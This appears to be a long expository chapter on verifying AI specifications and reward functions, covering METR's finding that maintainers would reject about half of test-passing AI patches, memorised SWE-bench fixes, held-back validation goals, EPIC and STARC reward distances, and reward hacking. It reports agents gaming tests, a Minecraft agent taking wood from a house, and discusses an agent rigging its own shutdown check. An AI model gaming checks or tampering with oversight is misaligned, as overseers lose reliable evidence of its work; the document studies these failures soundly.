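Equivalent mutants take up time because somebody has to read them to find out that they are harmless. At the same pace, reading all 11,035 survivors would take about 310 hours. Amaral and colleagues suggest running the tool on new code as people write it, which would leave fewer survivors to read at a time. Dismissing a mutant as equivalent is also risky. The shuffler always gives the same output as the original program, so someone comparing only outputs would say the change made no difference.

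A specification can also be checked before any code exists, by altering correct answers instead of the program. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes changing a correct answer and seeing whether the specification rejects the result. For instance, the items that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] have in common are [2, 3]. A rule that every item in the answer must be in both lists rejects [2, 5] but accepts [2], because it doesn't require the answer to include every shared item. Lahiri reports a specification with this flaw that GPT-4 had written and expert reviewers had labelled "strong".

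The results depend on which wrong answers the checker tries. Lahiri says they should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) draws such mistakes from Codeforces, a programming competition website where competitors try to find inputs that break one another's accepted solutions. The researchers had AI agents turn 581 Codeforces problems into formal specifications, then tested whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct answers and rejected invalid inputs and wrong answers.

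Testing specifications on wrong cases too made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted everything they should in 76.6% of the tasks, but only 57.8% of its specifications also rejected everything they should. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 82.4% and 77.8%. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with a program that has to find the first position of the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. The correct answer is 1, counting from 0, but a specification that only requires the chosen position to hold a 20 also accepts 3.

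GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct code for 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification, so the difficulty of the programming problems doesn't fully explain the failures. The model was also unreliable at judging its own specifications. When asked to assess 191 that had failed a test, it approved 49. Agarwal and colleagues use "soundness" for rejecting wrong answers, whereas Lahiri calls this "completeness" and uses "soundness" for accepting right ones.

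All of these methods depend on someone knowing which answers are right. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately settle this, and gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. A system called TiCoder finds cases like this, where candidate programs give different answers, and asks the user which answer is right. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that a few well-chosen questions can recover part of what the original request left out.

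### Asking a more expensive judge

An experienced programmer would reject the shuffling program after reading its code. Reading every solution takes a lot of work, which is partly why people write tests, but a programmer can read a sample of the solutions that passed. The sample has to be large enough that it would probably include a bad solution. If 5% of passing solutions are bad, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 60 has about a 5% chance. The sample should also come from the system that will do the work, because a stronger optimiser may pass the same tests in ways that a weaker one never found.

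In March 2026, METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, and the benchmark grades the patch with automated tests. In a real project, a developer submits the patch as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. METR wanted to know how many of the passing patches maintainers would merge.

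METR recruited 4 maintainers from 3 of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and had them review 296 pull requests that AI models had written for 95 issues. The models were GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

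The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had accepted all of them the first time. METR attributes this partly to subjective judgement, since the maintainers rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by the 68% baseline.

If an agent's patches passed the tests on 60% of issues and maintainers were willing to merge them on 25%, the raw gap would be 35 percentage points. Dividing 25% by 0.68 raises the merge rate to about 37%, so the adjusted gap would be about 23 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are about as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one.

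After this adjustment, maintainer acceptance averaged 24.2 points below the automated score across the five models, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the project and how much from the reviewer. All three gaps are in the same direction, though.

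Maintainers rejected some passing patches for poor code quality, which included ignoring the project's own standards. They rejected others for breaking code elsewhere in the project or not properly fixing the issue. These last two reasons are more serious because the tests are supposed to establish that the software works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches failed at their main job. With Claude Opus 4, more of the rejections were for code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker in this respect than the Claude models.

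METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a pull request after a review. It thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems and does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers also had to work without their usual automated checks, but they were asked to overlook missing tests, which made things easier for the agents. METR adds that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might get different results.

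Some evidence suggested that maintainer acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But the difference was much smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release. The evidence that a gap exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is growing.

An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's work passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 pull requests, 4 of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All 4 that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and 3 had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these 4, while people had averaged 1.3 hours on the original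 tasks. Four is a very small sample, and both projects have unusually high standards, but the problems are similar to those the maintainers later found.

A reviewer who reads the code can catch more problems than one who checks only what it returns, though even careful reviewers miss some. Outside programming, checking the reasoning behind an answer can also reveal errors, even when the answer is correct.

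### Tests that are too strict

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

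METR had found far fewer cases of tests rejecting valid patches. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where this had happened. The choice of samples helps explain the difference. OpenAI examined problems that models kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to be, whereas METR's 31 patches were a small group that it hadn't selected for finding faulty tests.

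Running a known correct solution would not have caught these flaws. Every human patch in METR's study passes the benchmark's tests, but this only shows that the tests accept one correct solution to each issue. Another developer might fix the same bug with a different function name or error message and fail the tests. To find such cases, a tester needs several different correct solutions, just as mutation testing requires several different wrong ones.

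Fixing an overly strict test can make it too loose. If a test requires one exact error message, its designer might change it to accept any message, including a misleading one. The designer then has to check the new test against wrong solutions as well.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original human fix for some of the problems, probably because the benchmark's problems come from public code that companies use for training. Better tests would not help, because a model that has memorized a fix can pass even a perfectly designed test without being able to solve a similar problem outside its training data.

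### Keeping part of the goal back

Machine learning researchers routinely check for memorised answers by keeping some of the data out of training and using it afterwards as a validation set. If a model does well on the training data but badly on the validation set, it has probably learned quirks of the training data. *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes doing the same with goals.

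A designer can easily hold back some examples from a dataset of thousands, but a goal such as "bring me some coffee" has no extra parts to hold back. The designer therefore has to describe the goal in more ways than seem necessary, including what the result should look like, what a sensible plan would involve and what should happen afterwards. The planner gets some of these descriptions, which the post calls the target goal. The designer keeps the rest, called the validation goal, to check the finished plan.

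In the coffee example, the target goal is that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The validation goal includes normal use of energy and water in the building, no loud noises, and the same number of people in the house as before. A plan to break into a neighbour's kitchen might well meet the target goal, but it would probably violate at least one of the validation conditions. A plan that also meets the validation goal gives some reassurance, because the planner was not trying to meet it.

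A commenter on the post mentions a real example from the video game Minecraft, where a Claude model that had to collect wood took it from someone's house. Checking the plan against a held-back condition that existing buildings should stay intact would have caught this.

According to the post, designers could easily spoil the method by changing the goal each time a plan fails and trying again until one passes. If each bad plan has a 10% chance of passing the validation conditions, the chance that at least one of ten independent bad plans passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The conditions would no longer be an independent test, because the designers would in effect have chosen the plan for passing them.

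Another commenter objects that the method would block good ideas along with bad ones. People want advanced AI systems to find unexpected solutions, and the commenter sees no difference in principle between a clever solution and one that exploits a badly written goal, since people call a solution clever if they like the result. Krakovna and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared the flipped Lego brick with AlphaGo's Move 37.

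The author replies that the difference is whether the plan exploits a gap between the written goal and what people want. If the validation goal contains only things people want, a clever plan that gives them those things will pass.

The commenter then draws a distinction that I think settles most of the argument.

 

Some conditions describe what people want for its own sake, such as a quiet house. Others only describe what they expect a solution to look like. The post's coffee list also includes using the kettle in the kitchen and the coffee grounds in the cupboard, which would rule out a good cup from the café next door. Conditions based on expectations block unexpected solutions, though the commenter says this may sometimes be worthwhile. The commenter thinks it is good practice to hold back conditions that people really want, as long as a failure leads someone to find out what went wrong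 with the goal. The author largely agrees and accepts that the post mixed the two kinds of condition.

The check is harder to rely on when the planner knows about it, because the planner may look for a way around the validation goal. The post proposes giving the agent a conditional goal: if the written goal is correct, pursue it, and otherwise shut down. To decide, the agent works out what plan it would make if it were pursuing only the written goal, then checks that plan against the validation goal. This works only if the planning step contains no hint that a check will follow. The designer can also make shutting down worth more to the agent than carrying on, so that if the agent rigs the check, it would do so in favour of shutting down.

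A third commenter doubts that the agent would leave the check alone. The author compares the agent to a patient who hopes for a negative medical test but doesn't tamper with the sample, because the patient needs the true result to decide what to do next. The commenter answers that the true result is useful to the patient because of what the patient already wants, and nobody can assume that an AI system wants what its designers want. The author responds that the conditional goal makes the true result useful to the agent even when the written goal is poor, but concedes in the post that building such a belief into an advanced system could be very difficult.

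## Can a reward function be shown to be adequate before it is used?

A reward function ranks everything a system might do, rather than passing or failing it as a test suite does, so checking one means finding out what ranks near the top. A reward function is adequate if every near-optimal policy, meaning one whose return is within a small margin of the best possible, is acceptable to its designers. These policies are the reward function's satisfying set. All of them have to be acceptable because training rarely finds the exact best policy and could stop at any of the others.

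The most obvious way to check a reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. Training often takes a lot of compute, and the results are hard to interpret, because an agent can behave badly under an adequate reward function if it learned poorly.

A bad reward function can also look adequate before deployment. Suppose the designers prefer outcome A to B, and B to C, but the reward function ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent heads for A, so the designers see nothing wrong. If something blocks the way to A after deployment, the agent heads for C, the outcome the designers want least.

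### Low error, high regret

When a system learns its reward function from data, designers can instead measure how far the learned rewards are from the true ones. In an invented example, an agent chooses among three actions.

| Action | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The mean error is only 0.50 × 0 + 0.49 × 0 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. But an optimiser picks C because it has the highest learned reward, and its true reward is 0. The regret is therefore 1, the maximum possible. Choosing actions at random in the same proportions as the data would give an average true reward of 0.745.

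Low training error in a reward function does not guarantee low regret, a problem Fluri and colleagues call an error-regret mismatch. The regret depends on the one action the optimiser chooses, and the reward function can be wrong about that action even when its average error over the data is low.

In this example, any mean error below 0.01 guarantees that the optimiser picks A. For C to overtake A, the errors on those two actions must add up to at least 1. This raises the mean least when all the error is on C, where it adds 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Making B overtake A would add at least 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.245. If C made up only one in 10,000 of the examples, the limit would fall to 0.0001, and if C never appeared, even a mean error of zero would not guarantee that the optimiser picks A.

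Testing on fresh data from the same source doesn't help, because C would be just as rare there. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that optimising a reward necessarily changes which situations come up, so a test on the old distribution can't establish that the reward is accurate on the new one. Softer optimisation does help. A quantiliser that keeps the top half of the data's actions would choose C 2% of the time and A the rest, giving an expected true reward of 0.98.

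### Different numbers, same preferences

Giving rare actions more weight would expose the error on C, but comparing rewards number by number can still misjudge how similarly they rank policies. Multiplying the true rewards by 100 gives 100, 50 and 0, which are far from the original numbers but rank every policy the same way. The rewards 0.01, 0.005 and 0 are numerically close to −0.01, −0.005 and 0, but the two sets rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues use this argument to reject straight-line distance as a way to compare reward functions.

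Designers also change rewards in a less obvious way, called potential-based shaping, to help an agent learn. They give each state *s* of the environment a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and add

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot walks from a start through a doorway to a goal. It earns 0 for the first step and 1 for the second. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The designers then give the doorway a potential of 5 and the other two places 0. The first step now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the second earns 1 − 5 = −4. The return is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, as before.

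The robot gets a bonus for reaching the doorway and a penalty for leaving it, so it can't gain reward by walking back and forth. With a plain bonus of 4.5 for every arrival and no penalty for leaving, the robot might go in and out forever. In general, potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, as long as the policies start from the same states and either run indefinitely or finish where the potential is zero.

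A third change matters when the environment involves chance. If an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, rewards of 0 and 2 for reaching them have the same expected value as a reward of 1 for reaching either. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution. They use an earlier theorem that two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of positive rescaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. A useful measure of the distance between reward functions should therefore be unaffected by all three changes.

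### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to ignore shaping and rescaling. It needs no trained policy and has two steps. The first is to canonicalise both reward functions, which means converting each to a standard form that is the same however the designers shaped it. The standard form of the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by action *a* is

R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ × (average reward for leaving *s′*) − (average reward for leaving *s*) − γ × (average reward overall),

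where the averages are over randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping raises the potential of *s* by 1, it lowers this particular reward by 1. It also lowers the average reward for leaving *s* by 1, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for *s′* works in the same way, and the last term removes any constant that someone has added to every reward.

The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms across a chosen set of transitions (moves from one state to another). This choice is called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Multiplying either reward function by a positive constant leaves ρ unchanged, so differences in scale do not affect the distance.

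EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that someone watching an agent would miss. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions for a small grid in which one route runs beside a cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends, the best route is the same under both, but if it sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27.

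They also prove an upper limit on regret. If an agent follows the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one, then

regret ≤ 16 × *K* × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

*K* measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions that the two best policies make. If those policies make some transition ten times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution, *K* must be at least 10. With uniform coverage, *K* can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 400 for only 10 states and 4 actions. With that *K* and γ = 0.95, the limit on regret is 128,000 times the size of the reward times the distance. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but the limit may be too large to be useful at the distances people actually measure.

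EPIC distances predicted training results well in a simulated maze. Two learned reward functions had distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, computed on transitions from random movement. Agents trained on them earned true returns of about −5.5 and −5.6, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Two other learned rewards had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents earned about −27 and −31. The gap between the two pairs persisted in a second maze with the wall moved, where the first pair's agents earned about −6.3 and −5.0 and the second pair's about −23 and −29. Within the first pair, though, the reward with the smaller distance gave the worse result in the second maze.

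Gleave and colleagues then built a reward function, Mirage, to defeat their own measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where the reward is higher than at the real goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so the measure put Mirage at a distance of 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any of the four learned functions, but agents trained on it scored about −30.

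This is the same problem as with action C. A mix of random movement and an expert's routes reached the spot more often and raised the distance to 0.40. In the three-action example, EPIC gives a distance of 0.37 if we weight the actions by their share of the data and 0.91 if we weight them equally. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions broadly, which requires some idea of where a strong optimiser might go.

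### STARC and the worst case

In *STARC*, Skalse, Gleave and their colleagues argue that regret should be measured against the range of true return, the gap between the best and worst policies, which EPIC's limit on regret does not do. A loss of 1 point is trivial if policies can differ by 1,000 points, but it is the largest possible loss if they can differ by only 1.

Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward R₁, and J₂ its expected return under the learned reward R₂. A distance *d* is sound if, for some fixed number *U*,

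J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ *U* × (max J₁ − min J₁) × *d*(R₁, R₂)

whenever J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). The left side is the true return lost by switching from policy π₁ to policy π₂. The condition covers every switch that looks neutral or better under the learned reward, including a switch to the policy that looks best of all. If *U* were 5 and designers could accept losing a tenth of the range, a distance of 0.02 would be small enough.

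A distance is complete if it also puts a lower bound on the worst-case loss. There must be a fixed positive number *L* such that, for any R₁ and R₂, some switch looks neutral or better under R₂ but loses at least *L* × (max J₁ − min J₁) × *d*(R₁, R₂) of true return. The distance between two reward functions must also be zero if each treats all policies alike. Soundness therefore means that a small distance guarantees a small loss, and completeness means that a large distance reflects a real danger. Researchers on formal specifications define these two words differently.

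EPIC is not sound in this sense in any environment. Suppose a delivery robot's reward includes 100 points if the next day is sunny and −100 if it rains. Sun and rain are equally likely, and the robot can't affect the weather. It also earns 1 point for delivering a parcel. A second reward function has the same weather points but deducts 1 point for the delivery. The robot controls only the deliveries, so the two functions rank its policies in opposite orders. But the weather points dominate the correlation between the two rewards, so the EPIC distance is only about 0.005.

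Gleave and colleagues' limit on regret still holds in this case, but it does not guarantee a small loss relative to what the robot could gain, because it multiplies the small distance by the size of the reward, which the weather has made very large. The distance can also be large when two reward functions put all policies in the same order. For example, removing the weather points from the first reward function produces one at an EPIC distance of about 0.71 from the original.

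Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) avoids both mistakes with a different first step. It canonicalises each reward function to remove both shaping and S′-redistribution, then normalises it by dividing by its size, and measures the distance between the results. One way to canonicalise is to pick any fixed policy and calculate how much better or worse each action is, on average, than following that policy from the same state. This removes the weather points because their expected value is the same whatever the robot does.

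STARC is a family of measures, since each step can be done in several ways. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version that halves the final straight-line distance so that it ranges from 0 to 1. For an agent that repeatedly chooses between A, B and C, canonicalising amounts to subtracting the average of the three rewards from each.

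| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True reward, average subtracted | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| True reward, normalised | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Learned reward | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Learned reward, average subtracted | −0.17 | −0.67 | 0.83 |
| Learned reward, normalised | −0.15 | −0.62 | 0.77 |

Half the straight-line distance between the two normalised rows is 0.91. Under STARC, the learned reward is therefore close to the exact opposite of the true one, although its mean error of 0.02 made it look almost perfect.

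Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC measure is both sound and complete, and that any two measures with both properties agree up to constant factors. Other measures should therefore not be expected to improve much on STARC by this standard. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

Experiments on small random environments compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions using 223 measures. The standard version of EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and a similar measure called DARD had 0.782. A comparable version of STARC reached 0.856, and one that measured size and distance differently reached 0.873. The choice of how to measure size and distance mattered much more for EPIC, and one variant had a correlation of 0.052.

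STARC was less precise in a continuous environment, where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate it from samples. The correct distance between the true reward for a simulated robot arm and a shaped version of that reward was 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimates for the other rewards were 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71, in the expected order. Skalse and colleagues think their estimation method turns all random noise into extra distance. Estimates like these can still rank candidate reward functions, but they can't show that one of them meets the theorem's standard.

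### When there is no true reward to compare with

EPIC and STARC both measure the distance between two reward functions, so neither can assess a reward function without another to compare it with. Researchers can supply the true reward for this comparison in a benchmark, but designers who had the true reward outside a benchmark could use it directly.

Gleave and colleagues suggest some partial substitutes. One is to learn several reward functions by different methods or from different data, then see which ones cluster together. Reward functions in a large cluster are more likely to be right because several methods produced similar ones. This evidence is weaker if the methods share a blind spot, as they would if none of their data included action C.

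A benchmark's creators could also pay once for a careful reference reward, based on a large set of human data, and compare cheaper rewards with it. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is at most the sum of their distances from a third. If the reference is within 0.10 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.05 of the reference, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true one. The 0.10 bound is the difficult one to establish. EPIC can also be hard to compute. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing it exactly requires access to every transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

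Another possible substitute is to infer people's true reward from their behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires an assumption about how people turn their preferences into behaviour, for example that they usually choose the best action and make random mistakes. Skalse and Abate used STARC to show that a very mild error in this assumption can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. A reference built this way could therefore be further from the true reward than the reward function it was meant to check.

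### Proxies that cannot mislead

Designers might avoid measuring distances if they could find a proxy that is safe to improve by any amount. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if one policy has a higher return than another under the proxy but a lower return under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

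Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, provided the robot simply cleans or doesn't clean each room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

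Whether a proxy that ignores differences in importance is hackable also depends on the true values. If the proxy gives 1 point for each room, and the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5 together.

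Even the safe examples stop being safe once the robot can act at random. We can see this with the earlier proxy, which rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, by comparing two policies that clean each room with some probability.

| Policy | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

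The first policy has the higher proxy return and the second has the higher true return, so the proxy is hackable after all.

Almost any proxy can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. A policy's return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it, so each reward function has a direction of change in these frequencies that increases return fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward differ at all, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. A robot that can freely adjust its action probabilities can make that change. Skalse and colleagues conclude that when all such policies are available, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats every policy alike. A proxy with exactly the same ranking is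 as hard to write as the true reward, and a reward that treats every policy alike is no use for choosing between them.

The problem remains even among policies that score well on the proxy. But Skalse and colleagues prove that some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists if the robot is restricted to a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in that theorem. The result can fail if the policies lie along a single line, as when they differ only in how likely the robot is to clean the attic. Return then rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along the line, so any two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.

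The same paper also covers agents that have the correct reward but make wrong predictions. Such an agent may plan with a world model, a simulation of how its environment responds to actions, and rate one policy above another when the reverse is true in reality. The paper proves that, apart from trivial cases, these reversals are essentially unavoidable when the agent has a large enough range of policies. Here, limiting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that reversals can be avoided. However, the paper derives a planning horizon that is safe by a weaker standard, which tolerates small reversals.

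These impossibility results are about unhackability, which requires that a policy with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return. Adequacy requires only that the policies near the proxy's maximum are good enough. Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot would accept a true return of 1.9. The proxy for the attic and the bedroom has a maximum of 2, so any policy within 0.1 of the maximum cleans at least 1.9 rooms on average, even if it ignores the kitchen. The proxy is therefore adequate, even though it is hackable.

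Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative, because the existence of a bad pair doesn't mean that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes another based on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original definition but applies it to only two policies: a reference policy and the best policy for a proxy repaired with human feedback. If the second policy scores higher on the repaired proxy, it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference under the true reward, though it may still not be good.

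### Sanity checks

A designer without a true reward can still check whether a reward function agrees with judgements that nobody would dispute. Knox and colleagues proposed such sanity checks for reward functions used in autonomous driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Knox, 2025) gives a simple driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50.

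The rewards seem to be in a sensible order, with 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so it still beats staying parked. If *p* is the crash rate, setting 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* to 0 gives *p* = 1/6, so driving has the higher expected return whenever the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If the designers think driving is worthwhile only when the car crashes less than once in a million trips, the penalty for a crash has to rise from 50 to about 10 million.

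This calculation takes a minute and requires no training. It also lets people decide what crash rate is acceptable instead of how many points to deduct for a crash, which few people can answer.

Muslimani and colleagues report that a survey by Knox and others found that reward shaping is common in research on autonomous driving, and they warn that careless shaping can introduce unintended biases. So designers can also check every bonus for loops like the one at the doorway. If a car earns points for approaching its destination but loses none for moving away, it can earn the same points repeatedly by driving round the block.

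### Misdesign by trial and error

In practice, most designers adjust a reward function, train an agent, look at the result and adjust again. Muslimani and colleagues draw on a 2023 study of this method by Serena Booth and others, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. One danger is overfitting, in which designers unintentionally tune the reward to one learning algorithm or one version of the environment. The agent they watch behaves well, but the same reward may fail with a different algorithm.

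Experienced practitioners found it surprisingly difficult to design rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, a small test environment used by Booth and colleagues. In the version that Muslimani and colleagues later adapted, an agent moves around a grid of 16 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, with as few as four weights to set.

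Not being thirsty is only a means to the goal, but if the reward for it is too large, an agent might stay beside the water. A designer can't easily tell from the weights alone whether the reward is too large, because that depends on how far apart the food and water are and how often thirst returns.

### Agreement with human rankings

Muslimani and colleagues propose a score for comparing a reward function with people's judgements. A person looks at pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did from start to finish, and says which of each pair is better. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how often the reward function puts the pairs in the same order. If *P* pairs agree and *Q* disagree, the score is

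(*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*)),

where *X* counts pairs that are tied only under the reward function and *Y* counts pairs that are tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. It doesn't require a true reward, and it ignores rescaling as well as potential shaping when the trajectories start from the same states.

The driving example has four options: the safe trip, the 90% safe policy, staying parked and the crash. These make six pairs. A sensible person would agree with the reward function on five pairs and disagree on one, because the person would rather stay parked than take a 10% risk of crashing. The score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

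Every pair counts equally, so a dangerous disagreement lowers the score no more than a harmless one. With 100 pairs and a single disagreement about crashes, the score would be 0.98. As with the mean error, designers need to look at which cases the reward gets wrong.

The trajectories also need to be varied, because those from one part of the environment can't reveal problems elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues therefore collect them from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories were highly correlated with scores based on 1,200. This suggests that people may need to rank only a few trajectories, though a larger environment might require more because agents could go wrong in many more ways.

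In a test of the score, 11 practitioners each chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty under three conditions. With only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and just over half did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time with the score, and 95% with the score and a chart of the rankings. Their average rating of the mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the score and to 1.83 with both the score and the chart.

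The expert's ranking in this study came from the task's own measure of success, so it was more reliable than a real person's judgements might be. The participants also received the ranking ready-made, and the study didn't count the time needed to produce one.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners a harder task in a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 people to set all eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert, judging 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants could watch 15 of them. All participants could see the return their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the alignment score, which changed as they adjusted the weights.

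The researchers then trained agents on each person's final reward function. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average when the designer had seen the score, compared with 20% when the designer had not. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, and the difference was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042). So the score probably helped, but the study was too small to show by how much, and agents still missed the pad in more than a third of attempts when the designer had seen it.

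The work was also slow. People adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore developed Soft-TAC, which trains a reward function to maximise a smooth version of the score. The ordinary score jumps whenever a pair changes order, so an algorithm can't improve it by small steps. In three simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC matched or beat the standard method of learning from people's preferences. In the driving game Gran Turismo 7, it captured distinct driving styles better than that method did.

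Once training maximises agreement with a set of comparisons, a high score on them is no longer independent evidence that the reward function is adequate. Designers would need to hold back other comparisons for testing, as they would hold back a goal. These should include trajectories from the agent trained on the new reward, since its behaviour may be unlike anything in the original clips.

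## What does judging the plan add to judging the outcome?

An overseer who reads the plan can consider what could have happened, which a single result doesn't show. Suppose a firefighter carries the mother down a staircase that collapses a second later. She gets out unhurt, so outcome-level evaluation gives the rescue the full 100. Someone who had read the plan and knew the state of the staircase would have scored the plan much lower and looked for another way down.

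### How much one success reveals

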